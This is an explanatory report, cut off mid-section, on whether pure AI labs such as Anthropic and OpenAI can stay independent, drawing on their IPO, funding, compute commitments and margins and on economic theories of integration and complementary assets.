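# Whether Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier AI labs will stay independent companies

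## The companies and what independence means

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known American ones in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division, and xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI are pure labs, meaning they have no other large business to pay for their AI work. Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for theirs with money from search advertising, social media, and rockets and satellites, respectively.

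Frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop, and newer ones soon overtake them. A pure lab therefore has to keep finding large sums from customers and investors, while a division of Google can get funding from its parent company. Whether pure labs can stay independent under that pressure depends partly on what "independent" means, because people use the word for several different things.

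### The five labs

Seven people founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. It sells access to Claude, a family of AI models that businesses use for programming, accounting and other office work. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these businesses paid about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of the $16.28 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing from their data centres.

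OpenAI was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT, the assistant that introduced this kind of AI to the general public, and Codex, a programming tool. It sells subscriptions and access billed by usage. Consumers made OpenAI famous, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers now bring in most of its revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Brockman also wants to combine Codex and ChatGPT into one system that carries out tasks on its own. The shift toward business customers and the combined system both take OpenAI further into Anthropic's market.

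Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division and makes the Gemini models. Google sells Gemini by subscription, offers it to businesses through its cloud service and builds it into its search engine. Advertising, most of it on search, still funds Google's other businesses. Similarly, Meta builds its AI division's models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and advertising on those services funds the work. Google and Meta are both platform companies, meaning that each controls products through which many people and firms reach other products. Either can release a new model to an enormous audience on the day it is ready.

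xAI makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it and later merged it into SpaceX, which sells rocket launches and satellite internet. SpaceX has a further source of income that complicates any simple picture of rivalry, since it rents computing to other labs. Kahn lists SpaceXAI, as the merged AI business calls itself, with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft as the four companies to which Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion.

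### What a lab buys and what it earns

A lab trains a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output is good. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user. Both use compute, the industry's word for chips, data centres and electric power. The lab pays for training before the model earns any revenue, and that cost is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Inference costs rise with every question a customer asks.

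In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn's report on its accounts. Research and development here covers training and the many experiments that lead up to it.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A lab that charges a customer $100 and spends $40 on inference has a gross margin of 60%. Gross margin excludes the cost of research computing, so a lab can report a high gross margin and still lose money if its next model costs more to develop than the current one brings in.

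Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, or run rates of $40 billion and $68 billion. The comparison is rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic's revenue had grown by around 47% in that quarter, so its run rate three months earlier would have been about $46 billion. For a business growing this fast, the run rate is a better guide to its present size than last year's accounts, but it assumes that customers keep buying at the latest pace, and many of them have no contract requiring them to.

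Labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a stated amount of computing over several years. A lab often owes the money even if it doesn't have the customers to use the capacity.

In a public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company's shares begin trading on a stock exchange. The company usually sells new shares at the same time to raise money. It must then publish regular accounts, and almost anyone can buy its shares. Ordinary shares carry votes, though a company can create classes of shares with extra votes or none.

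### Where things stood in early December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. The IPO price of $83, above the $70 to $78 the company had first indicated, valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic was the first standalone AI lab to list. SpaceX, which owns xAI among other businesses, had gone public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

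Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in its IPO, raised that to 980 million, and sold 1.127 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to buy more. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Even without the banks' extra shares, it was the largest IPO on record, ahead of SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion. In a separate sale at the same price, seven companies that make chips or memory, or rent out computing, bought another $26 billion of shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

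Anthropic's shares were volatile after the IPO. They closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the fourth session they had fallen below $83 (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*). Ten days later, on 4 December, they touched a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within the first twenty minutes of trading, according to a bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

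Published figures for Anthropic's total value may not be comparable. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, which is the share price multiplied by all the shares that exist or could be created through options and conversions. At $83 a share, that implies about 18 billion shares. 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026), published on 3 December, gives a price of $119.90 and a value of $1.57 trillion, which implies only about 13 billion shares. The most likely explanation is that the smaller count leaves out shares not yet issued. On the fuller count, Anthropic would be worth nearly $2.2 trillion at $119.90 a share. Comparing the two published values would suggest a gain of 5% since listing, although the share price had risen 44%.

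OpenAI was still private and raising money. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, cut its plans when AI stocks fell, and by early November had raised a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. The whole round might reach $20 billion. In March, investors had put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. Brockman says the company will be ready by then, and Kitson says it wants the new money partly in case the date slips again.

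### Four meanings of independence

In the plainest sense, a lab is independent if no other company owns it. It can have minority shareholders, and both pure labs have large corporate ones. Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports. A company with a tenth of the shares can profit from the lab's success and still have no power to close it, merge it or move its staff.

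Control is separate from ownership, because votes need not follow ownership. A lab has independent control if no outsider controls its votes or its board. One test is who could dismiss the chief executive, or accept a takeover bid that the managers opposed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its listing, describes an arrangement in which the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, a trust elects most of the directors, and the shares held by business partners mostly carry no votes.

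"Outsider" here means a party with a rival or commercial interest, such as a supplier that would like the lab's models for itself, because the worry about absorption concerns parties with another business to serve. Under this definition, neither Anthropic's trust, which has a public purpose, nor the nonprofit foundation that appoints OpenAI's board is an outsider. If the word covered anyone who does not work at the lab, Anthropic would fail the test, because the trust is meant to be independent of the company's management and its trustees have no financial stake.

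The third meaning is financial independence. A lab has it if it can pay its costs without a patron, meaning a backer whose money it could not replace. Selling shares to many investors does not create a patron, nor does borrowing from a bank when other banks would lend on similar terms. The test is whether the lab could still pay its costs if its largest backer stopped paying tomorrow. A profitable lab passes easily. An unprofitable lab may pass too, but only while other investors are willing to fund it, and OpenAI's autumn round showed that their willingness can change within weeks.

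The last meaning is the freedom to switch suppliers and sales channels without serious harm. Changing chip suppliers is hard because Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their chips differently, engineers tune a lab's software to the chips it runs on, and spare capacity on the scale a frontier lab needs may not exist anywhere at short notice. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note on the company, scores AI labs on "compute independence" (weighted 15%) separately from governance (weighted 20%). Separate scores are sensible because a lab's founders can control the votes while the lab still depends on a single source of chips.

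Having several computing suppliers protects a lab only partly. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The analyst also warns that capacity under contract may still lack power or permits. If one supplier fails, the lab can turn to the others only for computing that they have already built and not promised to someone else.

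### What a listing does and does not secure

A stock market listing most directly affects funding. By the end of November, Anthropic had raised close to $118 billion in new money before fees, including the sale to the seven partners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that it already had $131 billion on hand. The total is about $249 billion, which no single backer can now withdraw. Kahn puts Anthropic's compute commitments at as much as $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The payments are due over years, and revenue from customers will cover some of them, perhaps all. If that revenue falls short, Anthropic will have to raise more from investors at whatever price its shares then fetch. It would have to sell about 50% more shares at $83 than at $124 to raise the same sum, and its shares traded at both prices within about two weeks.

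The seven partners also supplied more than a fifth of the money from the November sales, and several of them earn revenue when Anthropic buys computing. The public offering alone brought in $93.5 billion, so the partners are not patrons in the strict sense. The listing added new backers without replacing the existing ones.

However, a listing can weaken a company's control over who owns it. A private company can usually choose its shareholders, but anyone can buy a listed company's shares, and a bidder can use the public price as a starting point. The allocation of votes is what stops a hostile buyer, and a company can write special voting shares into its charter whether or not it is listed. If Anthropic had listed with one vote per share and no other safeguards, it would have had the same money but much less protection from a takeover.

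A listing also doesn't change who supplies the lab or who sells its product. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google were the same on 20 November as on 18 November. The extra cash may eventually let Anthropic build or lease more capacity of its own, which would make it freer to switch suppliers, but that freedom would come from how it spent the money rather than from the listing itself. SpaceX's listing did not make xAI independent either. Investors can buy shares in SpaceX, but xAI remains part of it.

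### Three invented cases

Suppose that a lab's founders hold 60% of the votes and buy all their computing from one cloud company. The lab takes in $10 billion a year, pays the supplier $4 billion, spends another $4 billion on everything else and keeps $2 billion. Switching suppliers would cost it $3 billion in rewritten software and lost sales. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier asks for $5.5 billion a year. The founders can vote down any takeover bid, but they can't vote on the supplier's price. Paying the extra $1.5 billion for one year is cheaper than switching, but over three years it would cost $4.5 billion, so founders with cash in reserve would switch. Founders without it would stay, and their annual profit would fall to $500 million. If the supplier then offered to buy the company, they might well vote to accept.

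This lab is independent in ownership and control, and its funding looked sound until the supplier changed the terms. Judging the four meanings of independence one at a time can miss how they affect each other. A lab that has trouble switching suppliers can end up short of funding and then sell itself, even though nobody forced it to.

A wholly owned subsidiary has almost no independence under the four meanings, even if its parent has guaranteed its research autonomy in writing. The parent owns it, appoints its directors, pays its costs and decides which chips it uses. Under the guarantee, the scientists choose their topics and publish what they like, and on a normal day they may have more freedom than their peers at a listed pure lab with quarterly sales targets. But the guarantee is hard to enforce if the directors who would have to go to court are the parent's own appointees. Giving an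 outside body the right to sue would help, but a guarantee about research topics doesn't cover compute, so the parent could still move half the chips to paying customers without breaching it.

A lab can have a lot of research autonomy while being wholly owned by another company, so research autonomy is different from being an independent company. Still, many people reasonably care about research autonomy when they ask whether a lab is independent.

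The last case is a listed company with no controlling shareholder that makes half its sales through rivals. Its independence depends on what those customers would do if the rivals stopped selling its product. The immediate loss would be at most half its revenue, and less if some customers signed up with the lab directly. If two thirds of them did, it would lose a sixth of its revenue, which would hurt but which it could survive. If only a third did, it would lose a third of its revenue and probably its ability to pay for the next model. The rivals would lose money too, because they earn fees on each sale and customers who come for the lab's model tend to buy other services from them.

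A rival could also act more subtly than by cutting the lab off, such as by promoting its own model a little harder or pricing it just below the lab's. Anthropic is close to this situation. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained. In that draft, Anthropic acknowledges that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its models.

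The ownership of the real labs is documented, and control of them is almost as well documented. The entries on funding and switching are judgements as of early December 2026, and those for the two pure labs could change within a year.

| Lab | Ownership | Control | Funding | Freedom to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with large minority holders | Yes; founders and a trust | Yes for now; commitments far exceed cash | Partial; several suppliers, but nearly half of 2025 sales went through two rivals |
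| OpenAI | Yes, with large minority holders | Yes; a nonprofit foundation | Uncertain; still raising private money | Partial; sells ChatGPT directly, rents much of its computing |
| Google DeepMind | No; part of Google | No | No; Google pays | Google decides |
| Meta's AI division | No; part of Meta | No | No; Meta pays | Meta decides |
| xAI | No; part of SpaceX | No | No; SpaceX pays | SpaceX decides |

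## The argument that AI labs without another business will be absorbed

Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on outside investors and on computing that they rent from larger companies. Several commentators think that a lab in this position can't last on its own. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each generation of frontier models costs more to develop than the one before, so a lab needs ever more capital.
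2. Rivals match each new model within months, so prices fall before the lab has earned back its costs.
3. Platform companies can pay for AI out of the profits of their other businesses.
4. Investors will not fund a pure lab's losses indefinitely.
5. Pure labs therefore end up inside platform companies.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. A lab that runs short of money could also stop training frontier models and continue as a smaller company, merge with another pure lab, or go bankrupt. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the government should take over the labs instead. A shortage of money leads to a sale to Google or Microsoft only if a platform company can get more value from the lab than anyone else can. Economists were studying that kind of question long before AI labs existed.

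### Who has made the argument

The best-known version is Sebastian Mallaby's *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money* (2026), which the New York Times published on 13 January. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that AI works and that businesses are adopting it unusually fast, but he worries about timing. Most chatbot users pay nothing because several good chatbots are free, and a company that adds a paywall or irritating advertisements will lose users to the others. He expects this to change once an assistant has stored years of a person's conversations and habits, making it hard to give up. Developers could then charge for subscriptions, shopping services and much else.

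Until then they have to raise money, and he bet that OpenAI would run out within 18 months, by July 2027. According to press reports he cited, the company expected its yearly cash losses to grow from over $8 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by 2028, and it had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford to wait because their older businesses covered their costs. When OpenAI ran out of money, he wrote, Microsoft, Amazon or another company with plenty of cash would probably absorb it.

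Investors have so far been more generous than he expected. When he wrote, the record for a private funding round was the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2025. Two months after he wrote, OpenAI raised $122 billion. His deadline hasn't passed, but he has since made a weaker forecast with a later deadline. In a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, he saw a "real chance" of OpenAI running out of money within "the next 18 months". His reasoning fits Anthropic less well, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that already pay for what they use.

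Parts of the argument appeared as early as 2024 in SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Is Doomed*, written just after the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained a model not far behind OpenAI's GPT-4 with a twentieth of the computing. The article warned that Microsoft was an even greater threat to OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest partner and was spending over $10 billion on equipment for it, but kept most of its AI chips for other uses. In February 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that the company had no unique technology and no clear lead. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* argued that OpenAI could cut its losses by charging more, but that with competitors so close, this would risk slowing its growth.

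Some evidence shows that customers do switch between AI providers. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* reports that ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. It also reports that OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses. The traffic figures support the absorption argument because Google gained share. OpenAI's losses to Anthropic support it much less, because they may put OpenAI in trouble but don't weaken labs without another business as a group.

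The most recent warning about funding, *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2 December 2026), partly blames OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion on competition for money, since the largest data-centre operators alone had borrowed more than $350 billion from bond markets during the year. That figure also complicates the claim that platform companies pay for AI out of existing profits, because they are borrowing heavily too. Google's lenders, however, can count on its search advertising revenue for repayment.

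In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that a quieter kind of absorption is already under way. Large technology companies have been building stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as a hedge in case their own models fall behind, and Siegler thinks they stop short of taking control only because it would draw scrutiny. But these stakes don't let them merge a lab into their own business, and most of their shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

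Replies from the labs are harder to find. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) says he raised similar concerns with current and former OpenAI staff, including high running costs and competition from near-identical products. They told him that none of it mattered, because OpenAI would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Smith compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet however small the chance of winning it, and doubts that investors such as Amazon and Nvidia think that way. A more modest version of the reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that if a lab's models speed up its own research enough, a lead of a few months could grow, and rivals would no longer catch up in time to push prices down.

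### Inventors and the assets they need

To make money from an invention, an inventor usually also needs things such as factories, distribution, marketing and repair services. Teece calls these complementary assets in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper. Their owners often earn more from an invention than the inventor does.

His main example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI wasn't set up to provide. General Electric and a rival called Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could study EMI's scanner and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.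 That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another British company, Thorn, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric.

Teece thinks the outcome depends largely on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on whether the complementary assets are generic (available from many suppliers) or specialised. If the invention is hard to copy and the assets are generic, the inventor can remain a research company and sell licences, as Universal Oil Products did with its oil-refining processes. If the invention is easy to copy and the assets are specialised, the owners of the assets have more bargaining power and could, in an extreme case, take all the profit. Complementary assets matter most once an industry has settled on a standard design, because competition then shifts to price.

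Frontier labs don't fit fully into either case. A lab that runs its model on rented servers doesn't give customers the trained parameters, so they can't examine the model's internals, but that secrecy helps little if rivals develop an equally good model on their own. Computing is fairly generic if any of several cloud companies can supply it, unlike a place on the home screen of a billion phones. Programmers will often seek out a better coding tool, so a lab that sells one probably needs less help from a platform company than a lab that sells a general assistant to the public.

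### Ownership and the fear of exploitation

A lab that needs another company's asset doesn't have to merge with that company if a contract will do. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains why a contract may not be enough. In one example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make every decision about an asset that the contract leaves open, which they call residual rights of control.

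The publisher and the printer will normally still reach a deal, because both can gain from it. But each side knows that it will have to share the proceeds, so it invests too little beforehand. In the model, each side's final payoff is what it would get if talks failed, plus half of the extra value that an agreement creates.

Suppose a cloud company could spend 60 on a data centre built for one lab's models, and the lab could put in research effort worth 30. Together they would create value of 100, and neither could use its investment elsewhere. Once both had invested, neither would have an alternative to a deal, so they would split the 100 equally. The lab would gain 20, but the cloud company would lose 10, so it wouldn't build the data centre.

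Now suppose that the cloud company owns the lab. If talks with the researchers fail, the company can still run the lab's models and earn 60, while the researchers get nothing. If talks succeed, the company and the researchers split the other 40 equally, so the company expects 80 and is willing to build. But the researchers now expect only 20 for effort worth 30, so they hold back, as the company did before the merger.

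A contract could save the project without a merger. Anyone can check what a data centre costs, so the lab could agree to pay 15 of the 60 in advance. Each side would then put in 45, receive 50 and gain 5. Teece describes a similar arrangement in which Apple, wanting Canon's help with a laser printer, agreed to pay for a set number of Canon's copier engines. Compute commitments serve the same purpose, because a lab's promise to pay makes a supplier more willing to build. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and quarterly capital spending of just $46 million, which these commitments help to explain. Much of the capital that a lab needs appears in its suppliers' accounts, though the lab still owes the payments.

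A company's contracts can also conflict when it launches a product that nobody foresaw when signing them. OpenAI arranged for Amazon to be the exclusive outside cloud provider for its Frontier system, which runs AI agents in businesses. Microsoft threatened to sue if the arrangement breached its existing contract with OpenAI, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI’s Dead*. OpenAI wanted Amazon's business customers but also relied on Microsoft for computing.

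Grossman and Hart argue that one company should own another when its investment matters much more than the other company's. When both investments matter, they do better as separate companies. Grossman and Hart add that a client may gain very little by buying a law firm with a single lawyer, because the lawyer still decides how hard to work. A platform company that bought a lab would own the lab's models and contracts, but the researchers could leave. How much the buyer would control depends on whether the lab's value lies mainly in its models or in its staff.

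### The double markup

Two companies that trust each other completely can still earn less by staying separate than by merging. Suppose a lab supplies a model to a platform company, which sells a service built on it. The number of customers is Q = 100 − P, where P is the price of the service, and neither company has any costs.

A merged company that charges a price of P earns P × (100 − P). Its earnings peak at 2,500, when it charges 50 and has 50 customers.

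If the companies are separate, the lab charges the platform company a wholesale price W for each customer. The platform company earns (P − W) × (100 − P), which is highest when P is halfway between W and 100, so it sells to (100 − W)/2 customers. The lab therefore picks the W that makes W × (100 − W)/2 as large as possible, which is 50. The platform company then charges 75 and gets only 25 customers. The lab earns 1,250 and the platform company 625, or 1,875 together. Each has added a markup without counting the sales the other loses as a result. A merger would add 625 to their joint profit, and customers would pay 50 instead of 75.

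Again, a contract can achieve the same result. The lab could supply the model at a wholesale price of zero in return for a fixed fee. The platform company would then charge 50 and earn 2,500 before paying the fee, and any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 would leave both companies better off than before. The two companies could instead agree on a maximum retail price. If that maximum were 50 and the wholesale price were 30, the lab would earn 1,500 and the platform company 1,000. Real models cost money to run, so a lab would charge the running cost of each use plus the fixed fee. Such contracts are harder to write when neither side can predict how many customers there will be.

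The double markup also disappears if several labs offer nearly the same model, because competition pushes the wholesale price down to cost. A platform company could then buy from the cheapest lab and earn the full 2,500 without owning one. If rivals match each model within months, pure labs are more likely to lose money, but a platform company has less reason to acquire them.

### Why specialists survive

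*The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) gives a reason to expect companies to split up as an industry grows. It treats a company as a collection of tasks, such as buying materials, making parts and selling the product. Some of these tasks get cheaper per unit as volume rises. Each company has to do those tasks itself in a small market, but a specialist can do them for everybody in a large one.

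Training a model is a task of this kind, because its cost is fixed. If five companies each need a model that costs $10 billion to develop, building their own costs $50 billion in total. A specialist could build one, charge each company $3 billion and keep $5 billion. It couldn't charge more than $10 billion each, because the companies would then build their own. Google and Meta already do, which suggests they don't see a specialist's model as a good enough substitute, or don't want to depend on a specialist.

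Stigler's evidence was suggestive at best. The share of multi-plant American manufacturers in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% to 10% between 1919 and 1937, but he admitted that the data weren't conclusive. He also expected young industries to be integrated, because they need equipment and skills that nobody else supplies yet. A wave of AI mergers now therefore wouldn't refute his theory.

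Later work added conditions to this prediction. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed it in a model where companies compete and newcomers can enter freely, but entry is hard when a frontier AI model costs billions. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2005) found that companies may fail to coordinate on using specialists even when it would be efficient. For example, platform companies might all save money by sharing a supplier, yet none would want to be the first to close its own lab.

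A lab can also choose between competing with established companies and selling to them. In *The product market and the market for "ideas"*, Gans and Stern (2003) argue that this choice depends on whether an established company could copy the technology once it understood it, and on how much that company's complementary assets would add to the technology's value.

| | Established company's assets add little | Established company's assets add a lot |
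|---|---|---|
| It can copy the technology | Compete, and use the technical lead while it lasts | Sell, but only to companies with a reputation for dealing fairly |
| It can't easily copy the technology | Either can work | License or sell |

The top right cell is the difficult one because the companies with the most useful assets are often the most likely imitators. *Commercialization strategies for start-ups* (Belleflamme, 2012) gives the example of Robert Kearns, who tried to sell his intermittent windscreen wiper to Ford and Chrysler in the 1960s. The talks failed, and a few years later both companies were making almost identical wipers. After years in court, Kearns got $10 million from Ford and $30 million from Chrysler.

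Gans, Hsu and Stern, in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, tested similar ideas on more than 100 start-ups. They found that start-ups were more likely to cooperate with established companies when they had firmer control of their intellectual property and when specialised complementary assets were relatively costly to control. Cooperation includes licences and alliances as well as takeovers, so a lab that needs a platform company's customers may still have no reason to sell itself. Anthropic, for example, competes with the cloud companies by selling Claude directly, but also sells it through them.

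### Customers who would leave

A supplier to several rivals may be worth less once one of them owns it, because the others might expect the new owner to raise their prices, serve them last or learn their plans. The value of the chip designer Arm, for example, depends partly on supplying everyone. Suppose a lab earns $5 billion a year from each of four competing companies. If one buys the lab and the other three leave, the lab loses $15 billion a year in revenue. Leaving aside the cost of serving those customers, the purchase makes sense only if exclusive use of the model is worth more than $15 billion a year to the buyer.

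This protection is strongest when good alternatives exist, because customers who can't go elsewhere will stay no matter who owns the lab. It is weaker for a failing lab, because a buyer that pays a low price for the lab's researchers and computing contracts may not care whether the customers stay. The pure labs also aren't entirely neutral today, since both sell finished products, such as coding tools, that compete with those of companies using their models. Those companies evidently accept some dependence on a rival, and they might accept more.

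### Facts that would decide each premise

1. *Capital needs.* Spending on research computing can keep rising without new outside money if revenue rises faster. The best measure is that spending as a share of revenue, over several generations of models.
2. *Falling prices.* The relevant gap is how long rivals take to match a model on work that customers pay for, which may be longer than the gap on published tests. It also matters whether customers actually switch when a cheaper equivalent appears, and how much a lab earns from a model before then.
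3. *Platform companies' profits.* Their accounts show how much of their AI spending comes from cash that their other businesses generate and how much from borrowing. Their shareholders' patience matters too, since even a very profitable company can decide to spend less.
4. *Investors' patience.* The price and size of each funding round are informative, especially when the buyers don't also sell chips or computing to the lab. If a lab becomes profitable after paying for research, this premise no longer matters to it.
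5. *Absorption.* If a lab does run short, what matters is who bids for it, how many of its researchers and customers would stay, and whether a contract would give the bidder most of the same benefits. The lab's voting shareholders and the competition authorities would also have to allow the sale.

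## Whether selling access to models can pay for itself

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus with detailed accounts before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI hasn't published one, but the press has reported some of the figures it gave its shareholders. What customers pay covers nearly all of Anthropic's costs, including research, but falls far short of covering OpenAI's. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's position will last, because its customers can leave at short notice and its rivals keep cutting prices.

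### Metered use and subscriptions

Labs sell their models in two main ways. One is metered use, where a business or developer pays for each token (a piece of text slightly shorter than the average word) that the model reads or writes. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a research firm's profile of the company, lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 for text it reads and $10 for text it writes, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50.

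A programming agent is a model that carries out a coding task in many steps. If one reads 2 million tokens of a company's code and writes 100,000, the job costs $5 with Sonnet, $10 with Opus and $25 with Fable. Because agents reread files and test their own work, a customer's bill can grow quickly without any new users. Metered use brought Anthropic $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026.

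The other 21% came from subscriptions, which cost individuals $20 to $200 a month. OpenAI charges individuals $8 to $200 a month. Its most popular paid plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026).

A lab that sells subscriptions at a flat price bears the risk that some customers will use the model heavily. If ten subscribers each pay $20 a month, and nine of them cost the lab $5 each to serve while the tenth costs $120, the lab keeps $35. If a second subscriber starts to use the model as heavily as the tenth, the lab loses $80. Labs therefore cap what each plan includes and charge extra beyond the cap. When customers pay by usage, revenue rises with the cost of serving them.

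Labs spend money to serve free users. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and hundreds of millions of them don't pay, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which gives a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. OpenAI's gross margin in the first quarter was 39%, according to 龙 in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That was up from 33% a year earlier but below the 42% that 张 gives for all of 2025.

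The rounded amounts below compare the two labs per dollar of revenue. "Everything else" means each lab's remaining operating costs.

| For each dollar of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $0.15 | $0.61 |
| Research and development | $0.60 | $1.51 |
| Everything else | $0.30 | $0.51 |
| Operating loss | $0.04 | $1.63 |

Research is the largest cost at both labs. Kahn describes Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research spending as computing and infrastructure, but it probably includes staff too, because Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent only $8.9 billion on all its computing in those six months. If all the computing that didn't serve customers went to research, it took about 40 cents of each dollar, and researchers' pay and other research costs took about 20 cents.

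"Everything else" covers sales staff, administration and some of the stock that Anthropic gives its employees. It probably also covers the cut that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude, since Kahn describes the $2.4 billion as the cost of the tokens served. In that case, the 85% margin somewhat overstates what Anthropic keeps from its sales. If resellers handled half of those sales and kept a fifth of the price, they would take 10 cents of each dollar of total sales, leaving a margin of 75%.

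### Why the two revenue figures don't match

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through resellers differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) says that Anthropic regards itself as the principal in each sale, meaning the party responsible for delivering the product, so it reports the customer's full payment as revenue. OpenAI considers it more accurate to count only what remains after the reseller's share. Accounting rules can allow either method.

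Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs the lab $30. The lab has $50 left whether it uses Anthropic's accounting method or OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's, it reports revenue of $100 and, if it counts the cloud company's share as a selling cost, a gross margin of 70%. Under OpenAI's, it reports revenue of $80 and a gross margin of 62.5%.

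Differences in how the two companies count sales made through cloud companies can't explain the whole gap in their revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported about $7 billion more revenue than OpenAI. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales, or about $8 billion, went through cloud companies. To account for the gap, those companies would have had to keep almost nine tenths of that $8 billion. Operating losses are a safer comparison because they are the same whether or not revenue includes the cloud companies' share.

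### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. An accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, made up $72.4 billion of the loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

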